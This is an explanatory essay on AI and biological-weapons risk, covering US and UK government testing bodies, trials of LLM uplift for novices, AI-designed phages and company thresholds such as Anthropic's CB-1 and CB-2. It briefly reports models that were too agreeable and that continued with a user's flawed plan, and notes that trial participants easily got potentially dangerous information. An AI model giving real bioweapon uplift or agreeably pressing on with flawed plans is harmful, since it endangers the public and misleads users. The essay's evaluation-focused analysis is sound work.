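The United States started at about the same time as Britain. In November 2023, the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST is a civilian agency with a long record in measurement but none in biological weapons. Most of the government's knowledge of those weapons is held by other agencies, and much of it requires a security clearance.

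The Energy Department's national laboratories had some of that knowledge. Several of these research centres work on nuclear weapons and also employ chemists and biologists. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden told the department to develop tools to test whether AI models could produce outputs that created nuclear, chemical or biological threats. Laboratory staff can write questions based on classified material and recognise dangerous answers that a civilian tester might miss.

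In November 2024, the institute brought these bodies together in a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security. Its members came from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The institute, a civilian body, could then deal with the companies while the security agencies supplied expertise. This partly addressed the complaint in the DHS report that too many offices were doing separate pieces of the work.

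The institute had by then agreed with its British counterpart to test models jointly. The two published pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 a month later. These evaluations were probably the high point of the two governments' public cooperation on such testing.

Both institutes then changed their names. The British one replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025, and the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* made national security and crime the institute's main concerns. Under President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center kept its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic and went on testing models for biological and other security risks, although its new name suggested less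 interest in safety.

### The American changes of 2026

In April 2026, the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign only days after he started. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. In May, CAISI announced that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, but the White House made it take the announcement down.

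In June, Trump signed an executive order that asked AI companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want to slow innovation. The Journal linked the change of direction to models such as Anthropic's Mythos that can carry out cyberattacks, so biological weapons may not have been the main concern.

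Thirty days is enough for question sets and agent tasks, which computers can run overnight. It leaves little time to check a protocol in a laboratory, and far too little to run a large trial with beginners. Unless companies provide access earlier, testers will have to rely mostly on the methods that least resemble a real attack.

A national security memorandum from the same week named security officials but not CAISI in its section on AI threats. Then officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order. People familiar with the dispute told the Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. Other officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI continued to test models internally.

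The security officials had a reasonable case for taking part in testing, since they know more about attackers than the Commerce Department does and can see intelligence that most civilian testers cannot. But they could have taken part without silencing CAISI, because the 2024 taskforce had already given several security agencies a role. OpenAI argued for strengthening CAISI, but its support is weak evidence that CAISI was doing a good job, because the company knows CAISI well and may prefer it to an agency more likely to delay a release.

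Congress was more sympathetic. In late June, a House committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In July, AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, so at least one of the center's findings still reached the public through the British institute.

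The White House finished its framework for testing new models by the start of August but did not release it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that outsiders could not tell what standards the companies had to meet. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or say who took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive".

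The White House also had few people to interpret a biological result. UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological*, a Ukrainian summary of an August 2026 Washington Post article, says that about 30 specialists worked on biosecurity at the White House at the end of Biden's term. At times under Trump, nobody worked on it full-time. By August, the group consisted of a junior research fellow without access to classified information, a part-time RAND employee, two people from the CIA and an Air Force doctor.

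A small White House team is less likely to notice when a company's account is incomplete, though headcount is a crude measure because most government biosecurity experts work in other departments. The Post also reported that OpenAI had recently briefed the White House and about six agencies on biological threats. Officials should hear from the company, which knows its own models best, but they also need someone who can question what it tells them.

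As of the end of November 2026, the fullest recent account of the center is an Associated Press story of 8 November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It still does not publish its research, although members of Congress began asking why in August. Its director was removed in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is filling in. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

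Critics told the agency that political appointees might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. In October, Britain promised AISI an extra £120 million, about 16 times the American center's annual funding.

### Secrecy and publication

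Governments have good reasons to keep parts of this work secret. Published test questions could help an attacker, and companies may be more willing to share an unreleased model if they know its weaknesses won't be made public.

Outsiders cannot find mistakes in a test if everything about it is secret, but they can assess some of its findings without seeing the questions. AISI published its expert scores and described who counted as an expert, so readers can question whether the comparison was fair. It also gave an odds ratio with a confidence interval, so they can work out that "4.7 times" is less dramatic than it sounds.

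The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents the Trends Report as a remedy for the lack of rigorous evidence in public debate. The remedy is only partial because the report does not name the models in its biology results, although AISI names the model when it publishes a hacking result. AISI may be withholding the names to avoid telling attackers which model to use, but this also leaves customers and legislators unable to tell which company has the weakest protections.

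The American decision to withhold its entire framework is harder to defend. A testing standard can state which risks the government checks, whether it removes safeguards, what comparison it uses and who sees the result without describing anything dangerous. Officials could reasonably withhold a precise pass mark, because publishing it might encourage companies to aim just below it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to release the framework.

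Reviewers with security clearances who work for neither the developer nor the office that ran the test could examine the parts that remain secret. They could check whether the tasks resembled the threat and whether the testers pushed the model hard enough, then publish their conclusion without the details. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers, but would no longer have to rely on the word of a company selling the model or a government that wants it released.

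## Does AI help untrained people do the laboratory work?

AISI found that people with no scientific background wrote much better protocols for recovering a virus with help from a leading AI model. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would still expect most of them to fail in the laboratory, because written instructions leave out so much. For years hardly anyone tested this. The first studies measured planning instead, because asking people for a written plan is far cheaper than supervising beginners in a laboratory for two months.

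### Studies of planning

Soice and colleagues (2023) described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which non-scientists questioned chatbots about pandemics. According to Chan and colleagues, the chatbots had suggested candidate pathogens and ways to obtain them within an hour. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, point out that the exercise had no control group. A search engine might have led the same people to the same answers, so the exercise is weak evidence of uplift.

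In a RAND study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack, randomly assigning some to use the internet alone and others to use an LLM as well. They found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). If AI had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time. But with so few teams, the study could detect only a very large effect, and its models dated from the summer of 2023.

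OpenAI ran a larger trial in 2024, in which 100 participants answered questions about creating biological threats. Those with GPT-4 were slightly more accurate than those with only the internet, but the difference was again not statistically significant. These results reasonably supported the view, common then, that chatbots added little to a search engine, but the models tested are now several generations old.

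Planning studies of later models have given mixed results. Anthropic found notable uplift when it tested whether Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that this finding contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. It also reports that some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants.

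Gupta and colleagues, many of them at Amazon, asked non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that would each cause at least 100 casualties. For the biological and chemical scenarios, participants had passed at least one relevant university course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI. Some AI-assisted plans contained instructions as good as a specialist teacher's, but radiological attacks were the only type for which the researchers confirmed that AI gave a material advantage over the internet.

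Part of this study measured how much people improved an existing plan when they received the AI on a second day. No group spent a second day without the AI, so any improvement could be partly due to the extra day of thought. The comparison between people who started with AI and people who started without it doesn't have this problem.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test, released in spring 2025, to get closer to laboratory practice. Its questions are about fixing experiments that have gone wrong. Expert virologists with internet access got 22.1% right on questions within their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts.

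The scoring makes the gap between models and experts look a little wider than it is. Zhang and colleagues explain that these tests require picking out every correct statement from a list of 4 to 10. If a question has five statements, someone who judges each one correctly 74% of the time will get the whole question right about 22% of the time, while someone who is right 85% of the time will do so about 44% of the time. So a model can double an expert's score by being moderately more reliable on each statement.

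Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that his team was shocked at first, because troubleshooting had seemed to depend on years of practice. He came to think that people call such knowledge "tacit" partly because nobody can hold so many scattered facts in mind without long experience to connect them. An LLM can draw on that many facts without such experience. If he is right, some of what sceptics call tacit knowledge is a very large amount of ordinary knowledge.

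The test still cannot show that a beginner with o3 would succeed in a laboratory. An expert wrote each question, chose the relevant details and used the correct terms. A beginner may not notice that the cells in an experiment are dying, or know which details to mention. o3 also got more than half the questions wrong, and a beginner would often be unable to recognize the wrong answers.

### The eight-week laboratory trial

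*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the randomised controlled trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 volunteers to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, and the researchers blocked all known AI tools, including the summaries that appear above search results.

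Participants could have no more than two weeks' experience of the main laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, though, and half came from biological subjects, so they were probably better prepared than the average member of the public. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before being randomly assigned to groups. They could then attend up to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total.

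Participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The researchers called the middle three the core sequence because together they resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and no task used the product of another, so nobody could make anything dangerous by completing them all.

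Staff gave participants safety training and a goal for each task, but participants had to find out how to do the work and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

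The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059). The difference was larger among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, with success rates of 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner.

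These differences are only suggestive, because Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately and did not adjust for the number of tests. If AI had no effect and the four tests were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance that at least one was significant at the usual 5% level.

After seeing that so few people had completed the sequence, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. They also estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The 1.42 figure is the best single estimate from the trial, but it is less reliable than the main result because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

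They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. Anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones, so a few people who got started more easily could put their group ahead at many steps in a row. The results are still reasonable evidence that AI helped people get started and get further, although few of them reached the end.

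The trial was well designed in most other respects. The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began, and the people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them. After the study ended, the researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus because participants had received too little material to reach the original one, but they did so before learning who was in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over it. Kathleen Vogel, who has worked with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, sat on the advisory board.

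### What the trial could have detected

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. About 75 people in each group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and with only nine successes in total, the trial had much less power than planned.

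A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. The value of z₁ depends on how strict the test is, and z₂ on the power the researchers want. For an 80% chance of finding an effect with the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so the first term is 7.84. With p₁ at 6.6% and p₂ at 22%, the formula gives:

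n = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1716) ÷ 0.154² ≈ 77

A trial of this size could reliably detect a rise in the success rate from roughly 7% to 22%, but not a much smaller one. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement and is a little more sensitive. For that test z₁ is 1.645, and the detectable rise is from about 7% to 20%. With either test, AI would have had to roughly triple the success rate for the trial to detect the effect reliably.

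The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. By the formula above, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

A security agency would want to know about a doubling. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but only weak evidence that they made no difference.

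### How participants used the AI

The participants sent the AI an average of 23 prompts a day, and chatbots became their most frequent source of help. But both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. That makes sense, because it helps to watch someone do a task such as keeping cells free of contamination.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people who had the AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people who did not have it became more convinced that it would have helped. The two groups reported similar frustration and effort, so the researchers attribute the change in opinions to the limits of the LLMs rather than to the general difficulty of the tasks.

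Hong and colleagues also read the participants' conversations with the models. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. Assembling DNA went worse because the models had to analyse sequences and recommend particular materials, and they often got these wrong. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the correct ones.

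Some participants may have got less help from the AI than they could have. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. But participants who used the AI more, and those who uploaded more images, did no better at growing cells. These comparisons are observational, and people who are struggling probably ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit.

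### A small trial at Los Alamos and a large one on computers

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Over about three days, ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make harmless bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

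On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five who had the internet but no AI. With groups this small, chance would produce a difference at least this large in favour of AI about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the AI group had succeeded. The paper gives the final figure for the internet group as three of five, but its account of each attempt adds up to two. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the results harder to interpret.

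The pilot is more useful for what the researchers saw. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. This mostly stopped with o1, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

Zhang and colleagues, several of them at SecureBio, found a much larger effect in tasks done entirely on a computer. Their 57 participants, who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, worked on questions and design problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had taken four of the tests, and novices with AI beat them on three.

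The models were similar to those in the laboratory trial and included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. Their normal safeguards did not seem to hinder participants much, since 89.6% said they had little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information.

The headline figure of 4.16 is less precise than it looks. The largest gain on any one test was about fourfold, so 4.16 is probably not a simple average of the gains on all eight tests. Some participants had experience of testing or prompting AI models, unlike most people. A few found the exact questions from two public tests online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those tests early. These problems are unlikely to account for the whole effect, given its size.

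The AI models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so participants could have done better on many questions by copying the model's answer. The trial shows that novices with AI can get answers they could not have found themselves, but it is less clear how much they understood.

### Why the results can all be true

The need for manual skill in laboratory work only partly explains the difference between the two large trials. Suppose success requires both the right information, which AI can supply, and enough manual skill, and that the two are unrelated. If 10% of people have the information with the internet alone, 40% have it with AI, and half of all people have the skill, AI raises the success rate from 5% to 20%. The lack of skill halves both rates, but AI still makes success four times as likely.

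AI may also have helped much less in the laboratory than on a computer because the internet group already had most of the information it needed. The laboratory tasks were standard, with plenty of videos and guides online, and more than half of the people without AI managed to grow the cells. The computer-based trial used questions chosen to be difficult, which left AI more room to help. The success of so many people without AI is also a problem for sceptics, since people usually learn sterile technique from a mentor, and Hong and colleagues had expected more beginners to fail without one.

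People may also have failed to get correct information from the AI, or to recognise it when they did, as seems to have happened with the DNA task. The NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre reports a similar result in medicine, where people who consulted LLMs about medical scenarios made no better decisions than people who used ordinary searches or their own judgement. The LLM users often did not know what information the model needed, and got good and bad advice mixed together.

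Low statistical power may explain some of the gap between the two trials' estimates. The laboratory estimate of 1.42 could be as high as 2.62, and the computer-based estimate of 4.16 could be as low as 2.63. The trials measured different things, so their results need not match, but the true effects may be closer together than the estimates are.

How far this result applies to a real attack depends partly on why AI added little. If good instructions were already easy to find, AI might add more to weapons work, since few people post helpful videos about making weapons. If beginners could not tell good advice from bad, a more reliable model would help them even if they got no better at using it.

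The work may have been easier in the trial than it would be for a real attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, all the materials and no need to hide. They never had to combine the tasks into one project, and the researchers had simplified the DNA work. But participants could not study the tasks outside their sessions, they had only eight weeks, and most presumably cared less about succeeding than Anders Breivik did. Amodei worries about an AI that coaches someone through setbacks for months, which an eight-week trial can only partly test at best.

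### Newer models

The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and AI has improved a lot since. Participants had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Transformer reports that by December, OpenAI was describing GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which it called its strongest model for biology so far, and said it was not sure how the uplift it measured in tests would translate to the real world. Models such as Mythos and Astra have since overtaken both.

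No published trial seems to have repeated the laboratory experiment with a model released in 2026. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still cited the trial of mid-2025 models as their evidence on how novices perform in a laboratory. Google and Anthropic have gathered some weaker evidence by having experts try to get help with biological threats from Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6. According to Transformer, the models generally made experts faster but could confuse novices, because they were too agreeable, left out details and had poor strategic judgement.

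AI models also show signs of progress on tasks where the 2025 models were weak. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a method for copying DNA 79 times as efficient. Participants in the Active Site trial got some of their worst advice on copying and assembling DNA. But the claim comes from the company that sells the model, and a better method does not show that a beginner could follow it.

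Robots could eventually reduce the manual skill a beginner needs. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a system in which AI agents write a protocol, control a two-armed robot and check for mistakes. It grew cells about as well as people do by hand. They also describe three experiments in which a liquid-handling robot assembled DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. An attacker would still need access to such equipment, which is scarce for now.

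Trials like Active Site's are too slow to keep up with new models. Writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, a researcher on the trial says it took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it was running. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. He thinks finding people who can run such a study is a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial cost $1.9 million and, by his figures, one well-known set of biology questions cost $2.9 million.

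He proposes continuing to use quick tests for each new model and running a full trial about twice a year to check whether the quick tests are informative. If a trial showed that a company's safeguards were too weak, the company could then tighten them. He acknowledges that this would not work for irreversible releases, including any open-weight model, because people keep their copies.

### What forecasters concluded

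Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. Parry, Williams and colleagues found in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most overestimated both the novices and the AI. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it.

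The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, while the superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. The ranking could be partly luck, since there were only 17 virologists, but it fits the idea that experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner. If they do, officials should be careful about relying on virologists alone to judge what a novice could do with a chatbot.

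Survey respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause a large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. An outbreak counted if it killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

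They then estimated the risk if a future trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without, and their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. So a fivefold increase in laboratory success roughly doubled the expected risk of an outbreak. That seems sensible, because an attacker also needs a motive, has to obtain materials and release the agent, and because some outbreaks would come from accidents that don't involve novices. If half the people with AI succeeded, the median rose to 1.3%.

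These figures are judgements, like Ord's, from people who had just been wrong about the trial. They also expected only slow progress, with 7% of the AI group succeeding if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI scores on written tests have outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. Repeating the trial with current models would show whether laboratory results are also outpacing expectations.

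Even the highest of these estimates is for an outbreak far smaller than the catastrophes that worry effective altruists most. A risk of 0.3% a year implies about 0.3 such outbreaks in a century. To reach Ord's 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic, about one in nine of these outbreaks would have to be existential, or the yearly risk would have to rise substantially.

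## Could AI help experts and states create new agents?

The Active Site trial tested beginners because people feared that AI would increase the number of possible attackers. A trained virologist or a state laboratory already has most of the skills those beginners lacked. The worry with them, which Sandbrink raised about design tools, is that AI might help to make an agent that spreads more easily, kills more often or resists treatment.

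GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers only individuals and very small groups who want to cause an epidemic, and leaves misuse by states for separate analysis. A trial in which AI gives novices little help is weak evidence about how much it could help a government with trained staff and years to work.

### Viruses that AI models designed

The closest public evidence concerns bacteriophages (phages), which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit, used two AI models they had developed, Evo 1 and Evo 2. These learn from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, and can generate new ones. Scientific American reports that the models were trained on the genomes of more than two million phages. The researchers gave them a natural phage called ΦX174 as a template, and the models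 generated complete new genomes.

The team made and tested nearly 300 of these, according to Stanford University (2026). CAS, the American Chemical Society's information service, reports that sixteen produced working viruses. A mixture of the new phages stopped bacteria that had evolved resistance to the original one. Doctors may eventually use such phages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

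In Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*, Brian Hie, one of the researchers, said that no AI had generated a whole genome before. Generating a genome is harder than designing a single protein because many genes and proteins have to work together. The models started from a natural template, so the phages do not quite contradict the National Academies' 2025 conclusion that AI could not design an entirely new virus, but they make that conclusion seem less likely to last.

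Designing a human pathogen would be a much larger step. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and researchers had shown that it worked. ΦX174 has a very small genome, and the models had learned from millions of its relatives. A success rate of one in twenty was also good enough because researchers could easily test whether a phage killed bacteria in a dish. That kind of test can't show whether a virus would spread from person to person, so a designer would have far less idea which proposals would work.

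Chan and colleagues still think the gap between design and physical reality is narrowing. In protein engineering, researchers now connect AI models to automated equipment that builds and tests each design, then feeds the results back to the model. The phage work is good evidence that AI can propose a functioning virus under favourable conditions, but weak evidence about how soon anyone could do the same for a pathogen that infects people.

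### OpenAI's "High" level and Anthropic's two thresholds

AI companies have to decide whether a model is dangerous before anyone has misused it. They do this with capability thresholds, most of which they first designed with novices in mind.

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. In June 2025, OpenAI expected its next generation of models to reach that level, according to the EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*. The following month, OpenAI applied the rating to its ChatGPT agent product as a precaution. A separate level, "Critical", covers help for experts who want to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The "High" rating is therefore little evidence of what a model could do for a state laboratory.

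Anthropic (2023) calls its own rules the Responsible Scaling Policy, and has revised them seven times. They now contain two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
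- CB-2 concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it can replace the rare human expertise that is now the main obstacle to developing one. A well-resourced team could then do the whole job without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

Anthropic began taking precautions against the first danger with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had no proof that the model would help such people, but said it could no longer confidently rule this out. It has treated several later models the same way. A "yes" on CB-1 therefore partly reflects uncertainty, and does not mean Anthropic has found that science graduates can now make weapons.

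### How Mythos 5 could help experts and still fall short

The hardest case so far has been Claude Mythos 5. In the model's system card, the document in which a developer publishes its test results, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not cross CB-2. It also wrote that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". These statements are consistent because CB-2 tests whether the model can replace a specialist, and a model can be very helpful without doing that.

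Suppose a team with a world-leading specialist has a 10% chance of success and a similar team without one has a 1% chance (both numbers are invented). A model that raised these chances to 15% and 2% would help both teams significantly, but the second team would still be far better off with the specialist than with the model. To replace the specialist, the model would have to raise the second team's chance to around 10%.

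Anthropic's best evidence that Mythos 5 might help experts create new agents came from a harmless exercise in plant science. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with a partner skilled in using LLMs, and each pair designed a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases and three were general microbiologists. After 16 hours, two of the generalist pairs had beaten all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Independent graders thought the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

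The result is striking, but only six pairs took part. If all of them had been equally good, generalists would still have had a one in five chance of taking the top two places. Nobody did the exercise without AI, so it cannot show how far behind the generalists would have been without that help. The estimate of working days is also only the graders' opinion.

Mythos 5 also did well on a test by Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, in which it had to predict how RNA sequences would behave and design better ones. Dyno had given the same problem to 57 people from the top of the American job market in that field. On average, the model beat at least three-quarters of them at design and nine-tenths at prediction. Experts who tried to get help with weapons called it the strongest model they had assessed, and several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a consultant.

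Anthropic also reported several weaknesses. Mythos 5 was good at combining published ideas but rarely produced new ones, and it tended to propose complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work. It sometimes identified a flaw in a user's plan but continued anyway. It gave optimistic timetables that reviewers repeatedly made it withdraw, and it failed to account for how small errors add up over a long project. In another trial, five teams planned a catastrophic scenario with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps. Each team consisted of a biologist, an operational expert and a heavy user of LLMs.

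Anthropic could not tell whether the model's biological designs would have worked, because nobody had built and tested them. The company also expected the model to perform worse in ordinary use than in tests, partly because the testers were unusually skilled at getting good results from it. That is less reassuring about a state, which could hire equally skilled people.

Judging a model by whether it can replace specialists makes sense if the worry is that more teams will become able to develop new weapons. It works less well for a state that already employs those specialists, because the model could speed up their work and reduce their mistakes without replacing anyone. A model that has not crossed the CB-2 threshold could therefore still increase what the most capable programmes can do.

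Anthropic revised the wording of CB-2 on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it published the Mythos 5 results. The earlier version concentrated on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification that better matches the danger it has in mind. The new wording may be more precise, but under the old wording Anthropic would probably have found it harder to clear a model that accelerates expert teams.

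To its credit, Anthropic restricted the public version's help with advanced biology even though it had judged the model to be below the threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* takes this as a sign that the important decisions now concern models below the threshold. It proposes warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on how much a model reduces particular bottlenecks.

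### Later verdicts and outside reviews

Anthropic has reached the same conclusion about newer models. In July 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 5 had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and in September it said the same of Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". It had called the risk of catastrophe from new weapons low for Mythos 5, but higher than for any previous model and significantly uncertain.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by an outside group using public evidence, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but finds the evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important exercises, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also think the RNA test may understate what the model can do, because they estimate that the human participants had two to ten times its resources.

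Their main complaint is that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk before release, although it had given outsiders an early version of the model to test for other dangers. Independent assessment matters more as a model gets closer to the risk threshold. Even a careless test can show that a plainly incapable model falls below it, but near the threshold the result depends on which experts the company asks and how it weighs their opinions. The company also wrote the threshold and sells the model.

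SecureBio has shown one way to deal with this by reviewing an unredacted Anthropic risk report, which covers all the company's models together. The critics of the Mythos 5.1 verdict want something similar for every major release, with an outside assessor who would see all the private data, ask follow-up questions and publish its own conclusions. The public, without seeing anything dangerous, would learn whether a qualified reader found the argument convincing. SecureBio already knew something about the subject because it had helped design several of the tests that Anthropic uses. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewer.

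The kind of test also needs to change. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of the biological tests in Anthropic's published results, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's. These questions are useful for comparing models, but a state laboratory probably has enough people who can answer them.

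### What the United States alleges about state programmes

The State Department reports every year on whether countries are keeping their arms-control promises. It does so with the agreement of the US intelligence community, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) explains. The department's *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* (2025) has entries on China, North Korea, Iran and Russia under the Biological Weapons Convention.

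The accusation against North Korea is stronger and more specific than the one against China. According to the passage quoted in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025), North Korea has "a dedicated, national-level offensive" programme and has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s. The Washington Times (2025) reports that China's military continued research into organisms and toxins with possible military uses in 2024, and used AI in that work. "Possible military uses" could describe either defensive or offensive research, since a laboratory that studies toxins to protect soldiers may look much like one that studies them for attack.

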